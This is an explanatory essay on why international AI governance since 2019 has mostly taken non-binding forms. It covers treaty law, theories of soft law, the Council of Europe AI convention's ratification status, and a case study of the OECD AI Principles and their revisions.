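# Why international AI governance since 2019 has relied on declarations and codes

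## Binding and non-binding instruments, and the record since 2019

International AI governance consists of the agreements and institutions through which governments try to coordinate how they handle artificial intelligence (AI). It took recognisable shape in May 2019, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted a set of AI principles. The G7 and G20 groups of large economies, UNESCO, the United Nations General Assembly, the Council of Europe and a series of AI summits have since added other texts. Governments can ignore almost all of these texts without breaking international law. The exception is a convention from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 European states, but the convention had not taken effect by late October 2026.

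A treaty is a written agreement between states that has legal force. Declarations, recommendations and codes without that force are called non-binding instruments, or soft law. The two differ only in legal form, so a declaration may contain more demanding commitments for governments than a treaty does.

### What makes a text binding

The rules for distinguishing binding from non-binding instruments come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", whatever its title and whether it fills one document or several. To meet the quoted condition, the states must have intended to create legal rights and duties between themselves. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. If one party breaches it, the others can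 seek a remedy under international law. A government that abandons a declaration may face political consequences, but it incurs no legal liability.

An instrument's title does not reliably show whether it is binding. *IntLawNER* (2026), a dataset for training software to recognise the names of legal instruments, has its annotators check whether states concluded the text as a binding agreement under international law. The Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984, on the future of Hong Kong, meets this test despite its title. It is a treaty, and the two governments registered it with the United Nations. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights does not meet the test, because the General Assembly adopted it as a declaration, although parts of it may reflect customary law (the unwritten rules that arise when states follow a practice and accept it as law).

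An instrument's wording and final articles usually indicate whether it is binding. A treaty says what the parties "shall" do and ends with articles on ratification and entry into force. Non-binding texts tend to use "should" and to lack those final articles. These signs can mislead, at least in national practice. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of 101 instruments, found mandatory language in non-binding texts.

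### Obligation, precision and delegation

People often call an agreement "weak" without saying in what respect. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes three properties. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds those it addresses. Precision is how clearly the rule specifies the conduct it requires or forbids. Delegation is the authority that states give a third party, such as a court or a secretariat, to interpret the rules, apply them and settle disputes. Each property can be high while the others are low.

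The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer is a binding treaty, but most of its substantive commitments were general exhortations. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, an agreement between the two sides of the Cold War, was expressly non-binding, but parts of it were quite precise. It called on states to give at least 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. Agreements also vary in how much authority they delegate. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and precise but delegates almost no authority, whereas members of the World Trade Organization gave a tribunal authority to interpret their agreements.

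Abbott and colleagues deliberately excluded from the definition both how strict the rules are and whether states comply with them. A non-binding declaration could have the same substance as a treaty, word for word. So an AI text's non-binding status is not by itself evidence that the text is undemanding or that governments ignore it.

On these three measures the AI convention resembles the ozone convention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes its duties as principles for each party to carry out in domestic law. That makes it a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the detail to later protocols, decisions or national law. More precise rules can follow. Two years after the ozone convention, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which is both binding and precise. By contrast with the AI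 convention, the G7's code for AI developers contains eleven fairly specific commitments but imposes no legal obligation. Delegation is almost absent everywhere. The General Assembly created a scientific panel and a governance dialogue on AI in August 2025, but neither can interpret a rule or decide a dispute.

### From signature to entry into force

When a state signs a treaty, it expresses formal support for the text and normally takes on only a limited duty, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, not to defeat the treaty's purpose before the treaty binds it. Ratification is the later act by which the state accepts the treaty as binding, often after its legislature has approved. The treaty binds the states that have ratified it once it enters into force, which for most multilateral treaties requires a minimum number of ratifications. This can take years; the Vienna Convention opened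 for signature in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980.

The European Union signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. The European Parliament approved the EU's conclusion of the convention on 11 March 2026, in a vote that the Council of Europe (2026) called an important step in the EU's internal procedure. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, twenty months after signing, and is still the only signatory to have done so. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 20 states and the EU as signatories on 23 October 2026. The states include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so four more parties must ratify, including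 at least three member states.

The Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) gives the number of nations that had signed this treaty as of November 2024 as 37, but the Dutch register lists ten states and the EU at that date. The report probably counted the EU's 27 members separately, although none of them has signed in its own name.

### The main instruments, May 2019 to November 2026

Several of the later texts concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can perform many kinds of task. A model can leave the frontier without changing, because newer models surpass it. The closest category in binding law is the EU AI Act's class of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act sets specific duties and monitoring for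 this class.

| Date | Instrument | Form | Who joined | Whom it addresses | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019, revised May 2024 | OECD Recommendation on AI (the OECD AI Principles) | Recommendation | All 38 OECD members, eight to ten other states, and the EU | Governments | No |
| June 2019 | G20 AI Principles | Principles | G20 members | Governments | No |
| November 2021 | UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | Recommendation | 193 states | Governments, with ethical guidance for companies and others | No |
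| October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima principles and code of conduct | Code | G7 states and the EU | Developers of advanced AI | No |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Declaration | 28 states, including the US and China, and the EU | Governments, with expectations of frontier developers | No |
| March 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Resolution | UN members, without a vote | Governments | No |
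| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | Declaration | Ten states and the EU | Governments | No |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Company pledge | 16 companies at launch | The companies themselves | No |
| July 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building | Resolution | UN members, without a vote | Governments | No |
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | Annex to a UN resolution | UN members | Governments, with calls on companies | No |
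| September 2024 (opened for signature) | Council of Europe AI convention | Treaty | 20 states and the EU signed; only the EU has ratified | States and the EU, as parties | Yes, for those that ratify, once in force |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Declaration | About 60 states and organisations; the US and UK declined | Governments | No |
| August 2025 | UN General Assembly resolution creating a scientific panel and a global dialogue | Resolution | UN members | UN bodies and governments | No, though it creates UN institutions |
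| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Declaration | More than 80 states and organisations, including the US and China | Governments | No |

The OECD row gives a range because the sources report different numbers of adherents. Golpayegani and colleagues count 46, Darapaneni and colleagues count 47, and Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, counts 48 states and the EU. New adherents over time may account for some of the difference.

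The sources agree on legal force. Darapaneni and colleagues, who classify most of the same texts, conclude that one is binding and the rest are soft law. They add two regional texts from 2024, the African Union's AI strategy and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations' guide, both also non-binding.

The UNESCO and General Assembly texts cover the most countries, but they bind no government to regulate AI. UNESCO asked its member states to apply the Recommendation voluntarily, through legislation or other means. General Assembly resolutions are mostly recommendations to governments and have legal effect only on the UN's internal business. That internal power allowed the Assembly to set up a scientific panel in 2025 without a treaty.

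### How much of AI governance is non-binding

Several groups have tried to measure how much AI policy is binding. The most useful figures come from the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, whose database holds 734 AI policy instruments from 2011 to the end of 2024. Twelve are binding agreements and twelve are laws, together a little over 3% of the total (the institute's figure of 4% comes from adding two rounded shares). Recommendations, government programmes and voluntary commitments account for 80%.

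This is a fair guide to AI policy in general but a poor one to relations between states. Only 63 entries came from intergovernmental or supranational bodies, against 496 from government agencies and 78 from companies and their associations, and the institute does not give the binding share for each kind of issuer. Government programmes are the largest type, with 283 entries, and including them lowers the binding share because nobody would expect a national programme to take the form of a treaty. The "binding agreement" category is also loose. The only treaty on the institute's list of active binding instruments is the Council of Europe convention, which no party had ratified at the time. The database also covers only instruments on AI safety and alignment, broadly defined, and the institute suspects that it misses some texts from 2024.

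*How soft law is used in AI governance*, by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant for Brookings, reports 634 soft-law programmes from 2001 to 2019. A team at Arizona State University found them through a scoping review, a broad search meant to map a field. About 90% date from 2017 to 2019, and the public sector created 36%. Because the team looked only for soft law, its figures cannot show what share of all instruments is binding, and they end in 2019, the year the OECD principles appeared. Hoxtell, writing for the Global Public Policy Institute, cites more than 1,300 national and international policies in the OECD's database and calls the vast majority non-binding, but gives no percentage.

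In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) used a Council of Europe inventory that attributes 166 initiatives between 2015 and 2021 to international organisations and 154 to national authorities. Those figures do not separate binding from non-binding texts. The scholars judged that global AI governance leans towards soft law based on their own reading of the field, which they called preliminary.

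A short list is better evidence about agreements between governments than a large database. Of the thirteen main intergovernmental texts since 2019, one is a treaty, and it is not in force. The list covers only the most prominent texts, and a longer one would mostly add declarations and guides.

### The puzzle

Domestic AI governance, by contrast, has moved toward binding law. The Igarapé Institute found three comprehensive AI laws in effect by January 2025: the EU's AI Act, China's measures on generative AI, and a Peruvian statute. All three took effect in 2023 or 2024, and together they apply to about 23% of the world's population.

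The AI Act is binding and covers 27 countries, but it works like domestic law rather than an international agreement. As Golpayegani and colleagues point out, an EU regulation applies in every member state without further legislation and binds private companies directly. The member states had agreed to this way of making law in earlier treaties. In passing the Act, they regulated companies, including foreign ones whose systems affect people in the EU, but took on no new duty towards China, the United States or any other outside government.

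The domestic trend toward binding rules is uneven. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, half of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding AI instrument of their own. France and Germany rely on EU law, and Japan, Israel, Switzerland, Kenya, Chile, Nigeria and South Africa have no binding law that covers general-purpose AI. Darapaneni and colleagues report that in July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. They also note that the main federal instrument in the United States changed twice in fifteen months, leaving sectoral statutes, a voluntary federal risk framework and state laws.

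Even with those qualifications, governments increasingly bind AI companies by domestic law but rarely make binding commitments to one another. A general reluctance to regulate AI cannot explain this, because the EU and China have both been willing to regulate it. Uncertainty about the technology is a more plausible explanation. Legislators in Brussels and Beijing faced much the same uncertainty as diplomats did, but a legislature can amend its own statute when the technology changes, while a party to a treaty needs the agreement of the others.

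## Nine explanations for choosing a non-binding form

Scholars were asking why governments sign non-binding agreements long before any of those agreements concerned AI, and the difficulty of amending a treaty is only one of their answers. In *International Soft Law*, Guzman and Meyer (2010) compare governments with large companies. Companies sometimes sign a non-binding letter of intent on the way to a contract, but they rarely leave an important final deal unenforceable. It would be surprising, for example, if General Motors bought from its main suppliers without an enforceable contract. Governments regularly leave important final agreements non-binding, even though nobody can compel a state to keep its international promises. That ought to make them value treaties more, as one of the few ways to make a promise believable.

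### Reputation, form and substance

*Why are some international agreements informal?* (Lipson, 1991) offers an early explanation based on reputation. A state that enters a treaty stakes its reputation on keeping it. An informal agreement contains a less visible and more equivocal promise, and Lipson thinks governments choose it for that reason. They may want to avoid a conspicuous national pledge or the political obstacles to ratification, to settle something quickly and quietly, or to stay free to change or drop the arrangement later. Informal agreements can also address major issues, as the one that ended the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 did.

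SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, shows how equivocal such a promise can be. President Carter signed it in 1979 but gave up on ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Reagan administration also declined to ratify it, but announced that it "would not undercut" the treaty if the Soviets reciprocated. Both governments then followed its rules voluntarily for several years. Lipson recounts that Reagan kept criticising the treaty during that time and left it unclear which parts the United States would observe. Ratification would have allowed much less ambiguity.

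Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, separates an agreement's legal form from its substance and structure. Substance is how much the text requires states to change their policies, and structure is how the agreement provides for monitoring them and responding to breaches. Raustiala calls binding agreements contracts and non-binding ones pledges. Substance and structure vary by degree, but Raustiala treats every agreement as either a contract or a pledge. In May 2002, for instance, the United States and Russia chose a contract when they signed a treaty on nuclear weapons. According to a White House fact sheet that Raustiala cites, the treaty codified reductions that the two presidents had already announced.

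Other writers use "soft law" more loosely. Guzman and Meyer place it on a spectrum between treaties and purely political positions. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution*, borrow a broader definition from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, under which an instrument is soft if it is weak in obligation, precision or delegation. Even a treaty then counts as soft law if its wording is vague. The usual case for softer arrangements is that they let governments agree more easily, cope better with uncertainty, give up less sovereignty and compromise with states that want different things. A vague binding text can offer some of the same benefits. An explanation of legal form therefore has to show why governments gave up binding status, whether or not they also gave up demanding content.

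### The nine explanations

Applied to AI, the reasons that these and later writers give come down to nine:

- Speed: governments can finish a non-binding text sooner, partly because officials can agree to it without the clearances that a treaty needs.
- Uncertainty: governments cannot tell whether a rule that seems sensible now will still suit them once the technology has changed, so they avoid fixing it in law.
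- Shared vocabulary: governments mainly want common definitions and principles. Once they have agreed on these, nobody gains by departing from them, and the agreement needs no enforcement.
- Companies as the target: the conduct at issue is that of private developers, which do not normally become parties to treaties but can adopt a code or make a pledge.
- Wide participation: a non-binding text costs less to join, so more states will join it, including states with conflicting interests.
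- Sovereignty cost: governments do not want to lose freedom of action or accept outside review, above all in defence and intelligence.
- Ratification: a government avoids treaties because its legislature might delay or reject them.
- Rivalry: governments competing for a technological lead fear that a binding limit would hold them back while a competitor moved ahead.
- Verification: governments hesitate to bind themselves when they could not tell whether the others were keeping the bargain.

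Speed and ratification are both procedural explanations, and Guzman and Meyer doubt that procedure explains much. In the United States, officials need authority under the State Department's Circular 175 process, which involves other agencies, before they conclude a binding agreement. Competition regulators often prefer a non-binding memorandum, usually a modest promise to share information. But Guzman and Meyer argue that when an agreement has significant stakes, the paperwork is seldom burdensome enough to decide its legal form.

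They are even more sceptical that legislatures explain the choice of a non-binding form. Treaties have sat in the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee for decades, but most governments face no comparable obstacle. Authoritarian governments are unlikely to have a legislature that restrains them, and in a Westminster system the executive controls parliament. Even an American president can avoid the two-thirds Senate vote by making an agreement with the approval of simple majorities in both houses of Congress, or on the president's own authority. These points considerably weaken ratification as a general explanation, though less so if the United States has enough influence to set the legal form for everyone else.

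On uncertainty, Guzman and Meyer reject a common version of the argument, which is that non-binding texts are easier to amend. If a declaration rests on consensus, so does a revision of it. The advantage of the non-binding form, in their view, is that it lowers the price of acting alone. A state can openly depart from the agreed rule, accept some damage to its reputation, and hope that the others will adopt its new version. They call this the delegation theory, because states in effect leave the updating of the rules to whichever government is willing to lead. (This is not delegation to a court or secretariat.)

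Their example is nuclear trade with India. India's nuclear explosion in 1974 prompted the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which publishes non-binding export guidelines. These guidelines ruled out civilian nuclear trade with India. In 2005 and 2006 the United States negotiated a nuclear deal with India without going to the group first, and Congress changed the relevant American statutes in December 2006. Other members of the group, then 45 states, objected, but the group gave way in September 2008.

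Guzman and Meyer expect governments to choose soft law to keep rules adaptable when three conditions hold: they are unsure that today's rules will suit them later, they doubt that they could renegotiate, and one state or a small group can lead the others to a new rule. AI plainly meets the first two conditions. The third is more of a problem because the United States, the European Union and China can each promote their own rules, and cooperation may break down if several states offer competing amendments. Uncertainty about AI is therefore a weaker argument for the non-binding form than it first appears, at least for agreements meant to include all three powers.

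The model case for the shared-vocabulary explanation is the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, under which 27 members harmonised their ship inspections. Members are fairly sure they will not want to depart from the common procedure, so the agreement needs no penalties. Guzman and Meyer concede that a treaty would work equally well when an agreement enforces itself, so the choice between the two depends on small conveniences. Governments unsure of one another's motives might even prefer a treaty, in case they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating although both would do better if neither cheated. The explanation can therefore show that a non-binding form did no harm, but it is less good at showing why anyone chose it.

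Research outside AI supports the idea that companies are the target. *The Click-and-Commit World Order* (Durkee 2025) describes the spread of online platforms where states, corporations, cities, campaign groups and individuals publicly promise action on global problems. Within the UN system, the model developed in the Global Compact, a scheme for businesses, and in the Paris climate agreement. Treaties are poorly suited to such a mixed group. But governments have long used treaties to promise one another that they will regulate private conduct at home, as they do in the Council of Europe's AI convention. The need to reach companies therefore explains why companies sign pledges, but not why governments have made so few binding promises to regulate them.

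The explanations based on wide participation and sovereignty cost have a similar weakness, because treaties can also attract many members and limit the loss of sovereignty. Nearly every state has joined the 1992 UN climate convention, a binding text that Guzman and Meyer call quite vague. States worried about their freedom of action can ask for reservations, which exclude a provision as it applies to them, or for escape clauses, exit clauses and exemptions. Anyone who relies on either explanation also has to show why such devices were not enough.

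Mistrust can lead governments to want a treaty, even though rivalry and the difficulty of verification seem the most obvious reasons to avoid binding limits on a powerful technology. Verdier's *The Dilemma of Informal Governance* considers a government that sincerely wants to cooperate but does not know whether its partner intends to exploit it. In a formal negotiation, the partner can show good faith by accepting a burden up front, such as a hard ratification fight, or by making a commitment that would be damaging to break. Informal arrangements spare both sides these burdens, so the cautious government learns nothing about the other's intentions. The United States and the Soviet Union concluded binding arms treaties despite their rivalry, including the 1963 test ban. Rivalry therefore explains a non-binding form only if the advantage at stake is so large, or the means of checking compliance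 so poor, that even a treaty would not reassure the parties.

One of Guzman and Meyer's explanations, which they call "international common law", has little application to AI so far because no AI treaty is yet in force for a court to interpret. It concerns non-binding interpretations of binding rules by courts and international organisations. For example, the International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling in a case between Nicaragua and the United States shaped the law of self-defence for states that had no part in the dispute.

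### Loss avoidance: a worked example

Guzman and Meyer also offer a general way of weighing a treaty's advantages against its disadvantages, which they call loss avoidance. When a court orders a company to pay damages for breach of contract, the other party gains what the company loses, so their combined wealth is unchanged. Penalties between states seldom work this way. A government that breaks a treaty loses reputation, but the injured government does not gain it. If the injured government retaliates, say by raising tariffs, both sides lose. A binding form makes these penalties larger, which deters some violations but increases the parties' combined loss from each violation that still happens. In an earlier article, Guzman described the omission of monitoring and dispute settlement as part of the same puzzle, since it also makes promises less credible.

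Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a violation causes the parties a joint loss of 10, and the response to it adds a loss of 1 under soft law or 8 under hard law. Suppose also that the chance of a violation is 40% under soft law.

| Legal form | Chance of violation | Joint cost of a violation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft law | 40% | 10 + 1 = 11 | 4.4 |
| Hard law that deters little | 30% | 10 + 8 = 18 | 5.4 |
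| Hard law that deters a lot | 10% | 10 + 8 = 18 | 1.8 |

A treaty leaves the parties better off than a declaration would only if it lowers the chance of violation below about 24% (4.4 divided by 18). They are worse off if the treaty lowers it only to 30%, and much better off if it lowers it to 10%.

Guzman and Meyer distinguish three kinds of outcome, which the same numbers can illustrate. In 60 of 100 possible futures, the parties comply under either form, so the choice makes no difference. Under the treaty that deters little, in 10 futures they comply only because the text is binding, which avoids a loss of 11 each time, or 110 in all. In the remaining 30 they violate it anyway, and each violation causes a loss 7 larger than it would under soft law, or 210 more in all. This treaty therefore increases losses by a net 100, or 1 per future, which is the gap between 5.4 and 4.4. The treaty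 that deters a lot avoids losses of 330 and adds only 70.

The answer depends heavily on the stakes. If a violation did 100 of damage instead of 10, with the penalties unchanged, the loss under soft law would be 40.4, while even the treaty that deters little would reduce it to 32.4. This is a problem for anyone who defends non-binding agreements on frontier AI while also holding that a breach could be catastrophic. On loss-avoidance reasoning, great potential harm favours a treaty unless the treaty would deter almost nothing or would provoke far more destructive retaliation.

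Several of the nine explanations concern the numbers in this calculation. Where governments only want a shared vocabulary, violation is very unlikely and both forms have about the same expected cost. Rivalry raises the chance that a state will break the agreement whatever its form. Verification affects the penalty, since a government loses no reputation over a breach that nobody notices. If breaches were impossible to detect, a treaty would deter no more of them than a non-binding agreement, and the expected cost would be 4 under either form. The effort of negotiating and ratifying a treaty would then decide the choice in favor of the non-binding form.

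Guzman and Meyer reject the popular claim that states choose soft law because they dislike risk. A non-binding text makes it easier for a state to back out of its own promise, but also for other states to back out of theirs, so the overall risk may rise. They add that a state has thousands of legal commitments and can spread the risk to its reputation across them, much as an investor spreads money across shares. This is persuasive about reputation but less reassuring where another state's breach of a single agreement could do great harm.

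### Predictions for AI

Each explanation implies some pattern in the AI record, and some observation that would tell against it.

| Explanation | What it predicts for AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Governments pick non-binding texts when a deadline such as a summit is close, and finish them in months while treaties take years | A non-binding text takes as long as a treaty, or governments stay with declarations after years in which they could have negotiated one |
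| Uncertainty | Governments leave open the points that technical change could upset, revise their texts as the technology develops, and bind themselves on settled points | Texts go unrevised while the technology changes, or governments refuse to bind themselves even on points they treat as settled |
| Shared vocabulary | Texts mostly contain definitions and broad principles, which governments copy into their own laws without pressure | Governments that endorsed the terms go on using incompatible ones, or the text asks for costly conduct that some party has reason to avoid |
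| Companies as the target | Non-binding form is concentrated in texts for developers, and governments bind themselves more readily about their own conduct | Texts addressed only to governments are non-binding just as often |
| Wide participation | Non-binding texts attract more states, and more varied ones, than treaties do | Small groups of like-minded states avoid binding themselves too |
| Sovereignty cost | Resistance is strongest over military and intelligence uses, and states accept a treaty that exempts them | States stay out despite the exemption, or accept outside review of their security uses |
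| Ratification | Governments with difficult legislatures press for non-binding texts, and governments with compliant ones accept treaties | Governments that control their legislatures avoid treaties as well |
| Rivalry | Competing powers avoid binding limits on the capabilities they are racing for, while allies accept limits among themselves | Rivals bind themselves on frontier AI, or close allies refuse to |
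| Verification | Governments bind themselves only about conduct that others can check | Governments accept binding limits that nobody can check, or refuse limits that others could check easily |

Some of these tests are stricter than others. Signatories are easy to count, but a high count is weak evidence that a non-binding form was chosen to widen participation, since many states may sign a text because it demands nothing of them. Better evidence would be a draft that lost its binding language because a particular state would otherwise have left the negotiations. The uncertainty explanation is hard to refute because a reluctant government could call almost any point about frontier AI uncertain.

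### Inferring motives from the legal form

Governments may choose a non-binding text for opposite reasons. In *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, Roger (2016) gives two domestic reasons why states create organisations without a treaty. Governments may face constraints at home that make a formal organisation unattainable, or their negotiators may be relatively independent and want to keep control of what they do abroad. Roger adds that when states disagree about how formal an organisation should be, the outcome depends on power. A non-binding AI text could likewise reflect the wishes of one influential government, even if most of the others would have accepted a treaty.

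A government may choose a non-binding form because it wants strict rules. Guzman and Meyer agree with Raustiala that a state should be able to get stronger commitments in exchange for giving up binding status, so a government that wanted strict rules on AI might prefer a demanding declaration to a weak treaty. Raustiala also expects domestic campaigners to press for binding agreements, because they believe these change behaviour more and because treaties give them more chances to influence policy. Guzman and Meyer suspect that experienced groups learn when a non-binding pledge would serve them better. If so, the lack of a public campaign for an AI treaty would not prove that nobody wanted strict rules.

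The explanations also overlap. A summit declaration issued by many governments, including the United States and China, is consistent with five of them and gives little reason to prefer any one. Speed could explain the non-binding form because the summit set a deadline, wide participation because the signatories were so varied, and rivalry, verification and sovereignty cost because both great powers took part.

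Cases in which one of the suspected causes is missing are more informative. In a code agreed among seven allies, the need for wide participation and rivalry with China within the group are largely absent. An exemption for national security removes much of the loss of sovereignty. If governments still decline to bind themselves in such cases, something else must be stopping them. It is harder to rule out the missing cause. When several obstacles are each enough to prevent a treaty, removing one changes nothing, so a cause that appears to fail this test may still have contributed.

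## The OECD AI Principles: speed, uncertainty and shared vocabulary

The OECD AI Principles are a good case for testing the milder explanations, which are speed, uncertainty and the wish for a shared vocabulary. All three remain possible here, but rivalry and verification can explain little. China did not adopt the Principles, most of the governments that did were allies, and the text sets no limits that would need verifying.

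### A year from proposal to adoption

The OECD held a forum on AI in 2016 and a conference in 2017 before it drafted anything. In May 2018 its digital policy committee agreed to form a group of experts, aiming to produce a draft Recommendation during 2019. The group had more than 50 members from government, industry, trade unions, universities and civil society, according to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's work into a draft and approved it in mid-March. Ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019, a year after the committee had agreed to form the group.

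According to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the 36 countries then in the OECD were joined at once by Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. In June, at their Osaka summit, G20 leaders welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's. This brought in China, India and Russia, at least on general principles. But welcoming a text at a summit commits a government to less than adhering to the Recommendation does, and it did not include those three governments as adherents in the OECD's follow-up.

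Membership has grown slowly since. The OECD (2024) counted 46 adhering states in December 2023. By then, Colombia and Costa Rica had joined the OECD, and Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine had adhered as non-members. The EU brought the total to 47 by May 2024. The OECD website still gave that figure in January 2026, but an undated Al Riyadh Daily article, *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field*, counts Saudi Arabia among ten non-member adherents. That would make 48 states and the EU. Hoxtell gives the same figure, and it is probably the current one.

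### What a Recommendation commits governments to

The OECD's governing Council can adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, and Recommendations, which are not legally binding. The OECD describes a Recommendation as a political commitment and expects adherents to do their best to carry it out. The ministers who met in May 2019 therefore had a binding option available through the OECD, without a treaty conference, although some governments might have needed approval at home before accepting it.

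The committee was already aiming for a Recommendation in May 2018, before the experts had met. The Recommendation therefore cannot have been a fallback from a failed attempt during the drafting to agree on something binding. With this aim already in place, the experts and officials had no need to spend any of the twelve months arguing about legal form.

The OECD follows up on the Recommendation through reports and surveys. The committee had to report on implementation within five years of adoption. It must report again within five years of the latest revision, and at least every ten years after that. Since 2020 the OECD has also surveyed national officials twice a year about their AI policies. The survey now covers 70 jurisdictions, and by January 2024 the resulting database held 1,020 initiatives, 850 of them from adherents. In February 2026 the OECD added an index that tracks how far governments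 have implemented the Recommendation (OECD, 2026). Governments supply the survey answers themselves, and a government that does nothing faces no penalty.

It is hard to say how much this has changed policy. In its 2024 review, the OECD found that 41 of the 46 adherents had a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017. It took the large number of policy initiatives as a sign of the adherents' commitment to the Principles. But governments had many other reasons to want an AI strategy, and few would have left out the themes that most strategies shared with the Principles, such as research funding and skills, even without the Principles. The OECD was also evaluating its own work.

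### How much time did the non-binding form save?

The obvious comparison is with the Council of Europe's convention. Agent Liability, an online guide for businesses, dates formal work on it to 2019. (The guide is not a careful source, since it lists Australia as a signatory and the Dutch register does not.)

| | OECD Recommendation | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| Work began | May 2018 | 2019 |
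| Governments could join | May 2019, after 12 months | September 2024, after about five years |
| Took effect | On adoption | Not by 23 October 2026 |

On these dates, the treaty took roughly five times as long to reach the point where governments could join it, though this comparison overstates how much the binding form slowed the process. The OECD had been working on AI for two years before its committee decided to draft principles, so counting from 2016 would make its process three years long. The two texts also differ in content, because the convention's negotiators had to settle how far its duties would apply to private companies and national security. Drafters of a text without legal duties could leave those questions alone.

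The delay since September 2024 is easier to explain, because the wording was fixed by then. The EU took twenty months to ratify, and little of that time can have come from disputed content, since the EU was a willing party and already had much of the necessary law in place. In a declaration recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database, it undertook to apply the convention to private companies through its own AI Act. Other signatories have been slower still. In a draft resolution of 8 September 2026, included in Karamanli's report *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), a committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly was still inviting governments to sign and ratify so that the convention could enter into force.

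For the years before 2024, the effects of legal form and content are much harder to separate. Negotiators argue longer over a clause that will bind them, so the legal form probably accounts for some of the time spent on disputed content. At least two years of the gap are due to ratification, and so to the binding form. The other four years have mixed causes and can't all be attributed to the OECD text being non-binding.

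Speed is a reasonable explanation for the choice of a Recommendation in 2019, but a weaker one for later decisions. Ministers reviewed the Recommendation in 2024 and kept it as a Recommendation, although no deadline forced that choice. However, some of the same governments had been negotiating the convention in the meantime, so they may have thought one treaty was enough.

### Two revisions

The uncertainty explanation predicts open wording and revision as the technology changes, and the OECD Principles show both. They contain no technical thresholds. Under the Principles, developers and users of AI should provide information "appropriate to the context" and act consistently with the state of the art, which leaves much of the detail to be decided later.

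The rise of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, prompted the first revision. In November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, the OECD changed its definition of an AI system. Under the current wording, such a system is machine-based and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The OECD lists five aims for the changes:

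- to make clear that a system's objectives may be explicit or implicit
- to bring out the role of input, which may come from people or machines
- to cover generative AI, by adding "content" to the outputs
- to replace the word "real" with "physical" when describing environments
- to reflect the fact that some systems go on changing after release.

The digital policy committee approved the new definition on 16 October 2023, and the Council adopted it 23 days later, on 8 November. Those dates cover only the last stage, since officials must have worked on the wording beforehand.

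The second revision, on 3 May 2024, made broader changes to the principles. Adherents added references to misinformation, deliberate and accidental misuse, and environmental sustainability. They spelled out what information developers should disclose and added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. They also moved risk management to the principle on accountability and widened it to include cooperation with suppliers and users. The ten headings still covered the same subjects, though some became longer. Ministers voted on the revision about five months after the OECD sent governments a questionnaire in December 2023.

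Guzman and Meyer's point that soft law is no easier to amend holds for the negotiation, since the OECD's adherents still had to agree. But they avoided a second round of acceptance in each country, which a treaty amendment normally requires, and the convention's slow progress suggests that skipping this step saves considerable time. However, neither revision required anyone to give up anything valuable, so the quick agreement to add the word "content" to a definition is weak evidence that governments could quickly revise a rule about what their companies may build.

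The revisions offer little support for Guzman and Meyer's own theory, in which one state departs from a soft rule and the others follow. The closest example is a change to how the text lists the stages of an AI system's life, from planning to retirement. The 2019 text arranged them in two levels, while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the OECD in some of its own work, had been using a simpler single list. The adherents adopted the single list in 2024, with little effect on anyone's interests.

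### Treaties that leave room for change

Governments can write a treaty that allows for uncertainty. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas examine the case for a framework convention on AI, separate from the Council of Europe's and ideally open to all states. The convention's broad duties would bind the parties as soon as it entered into force, and a secretariat and a regular conference of the parties would organise work on later protocols.

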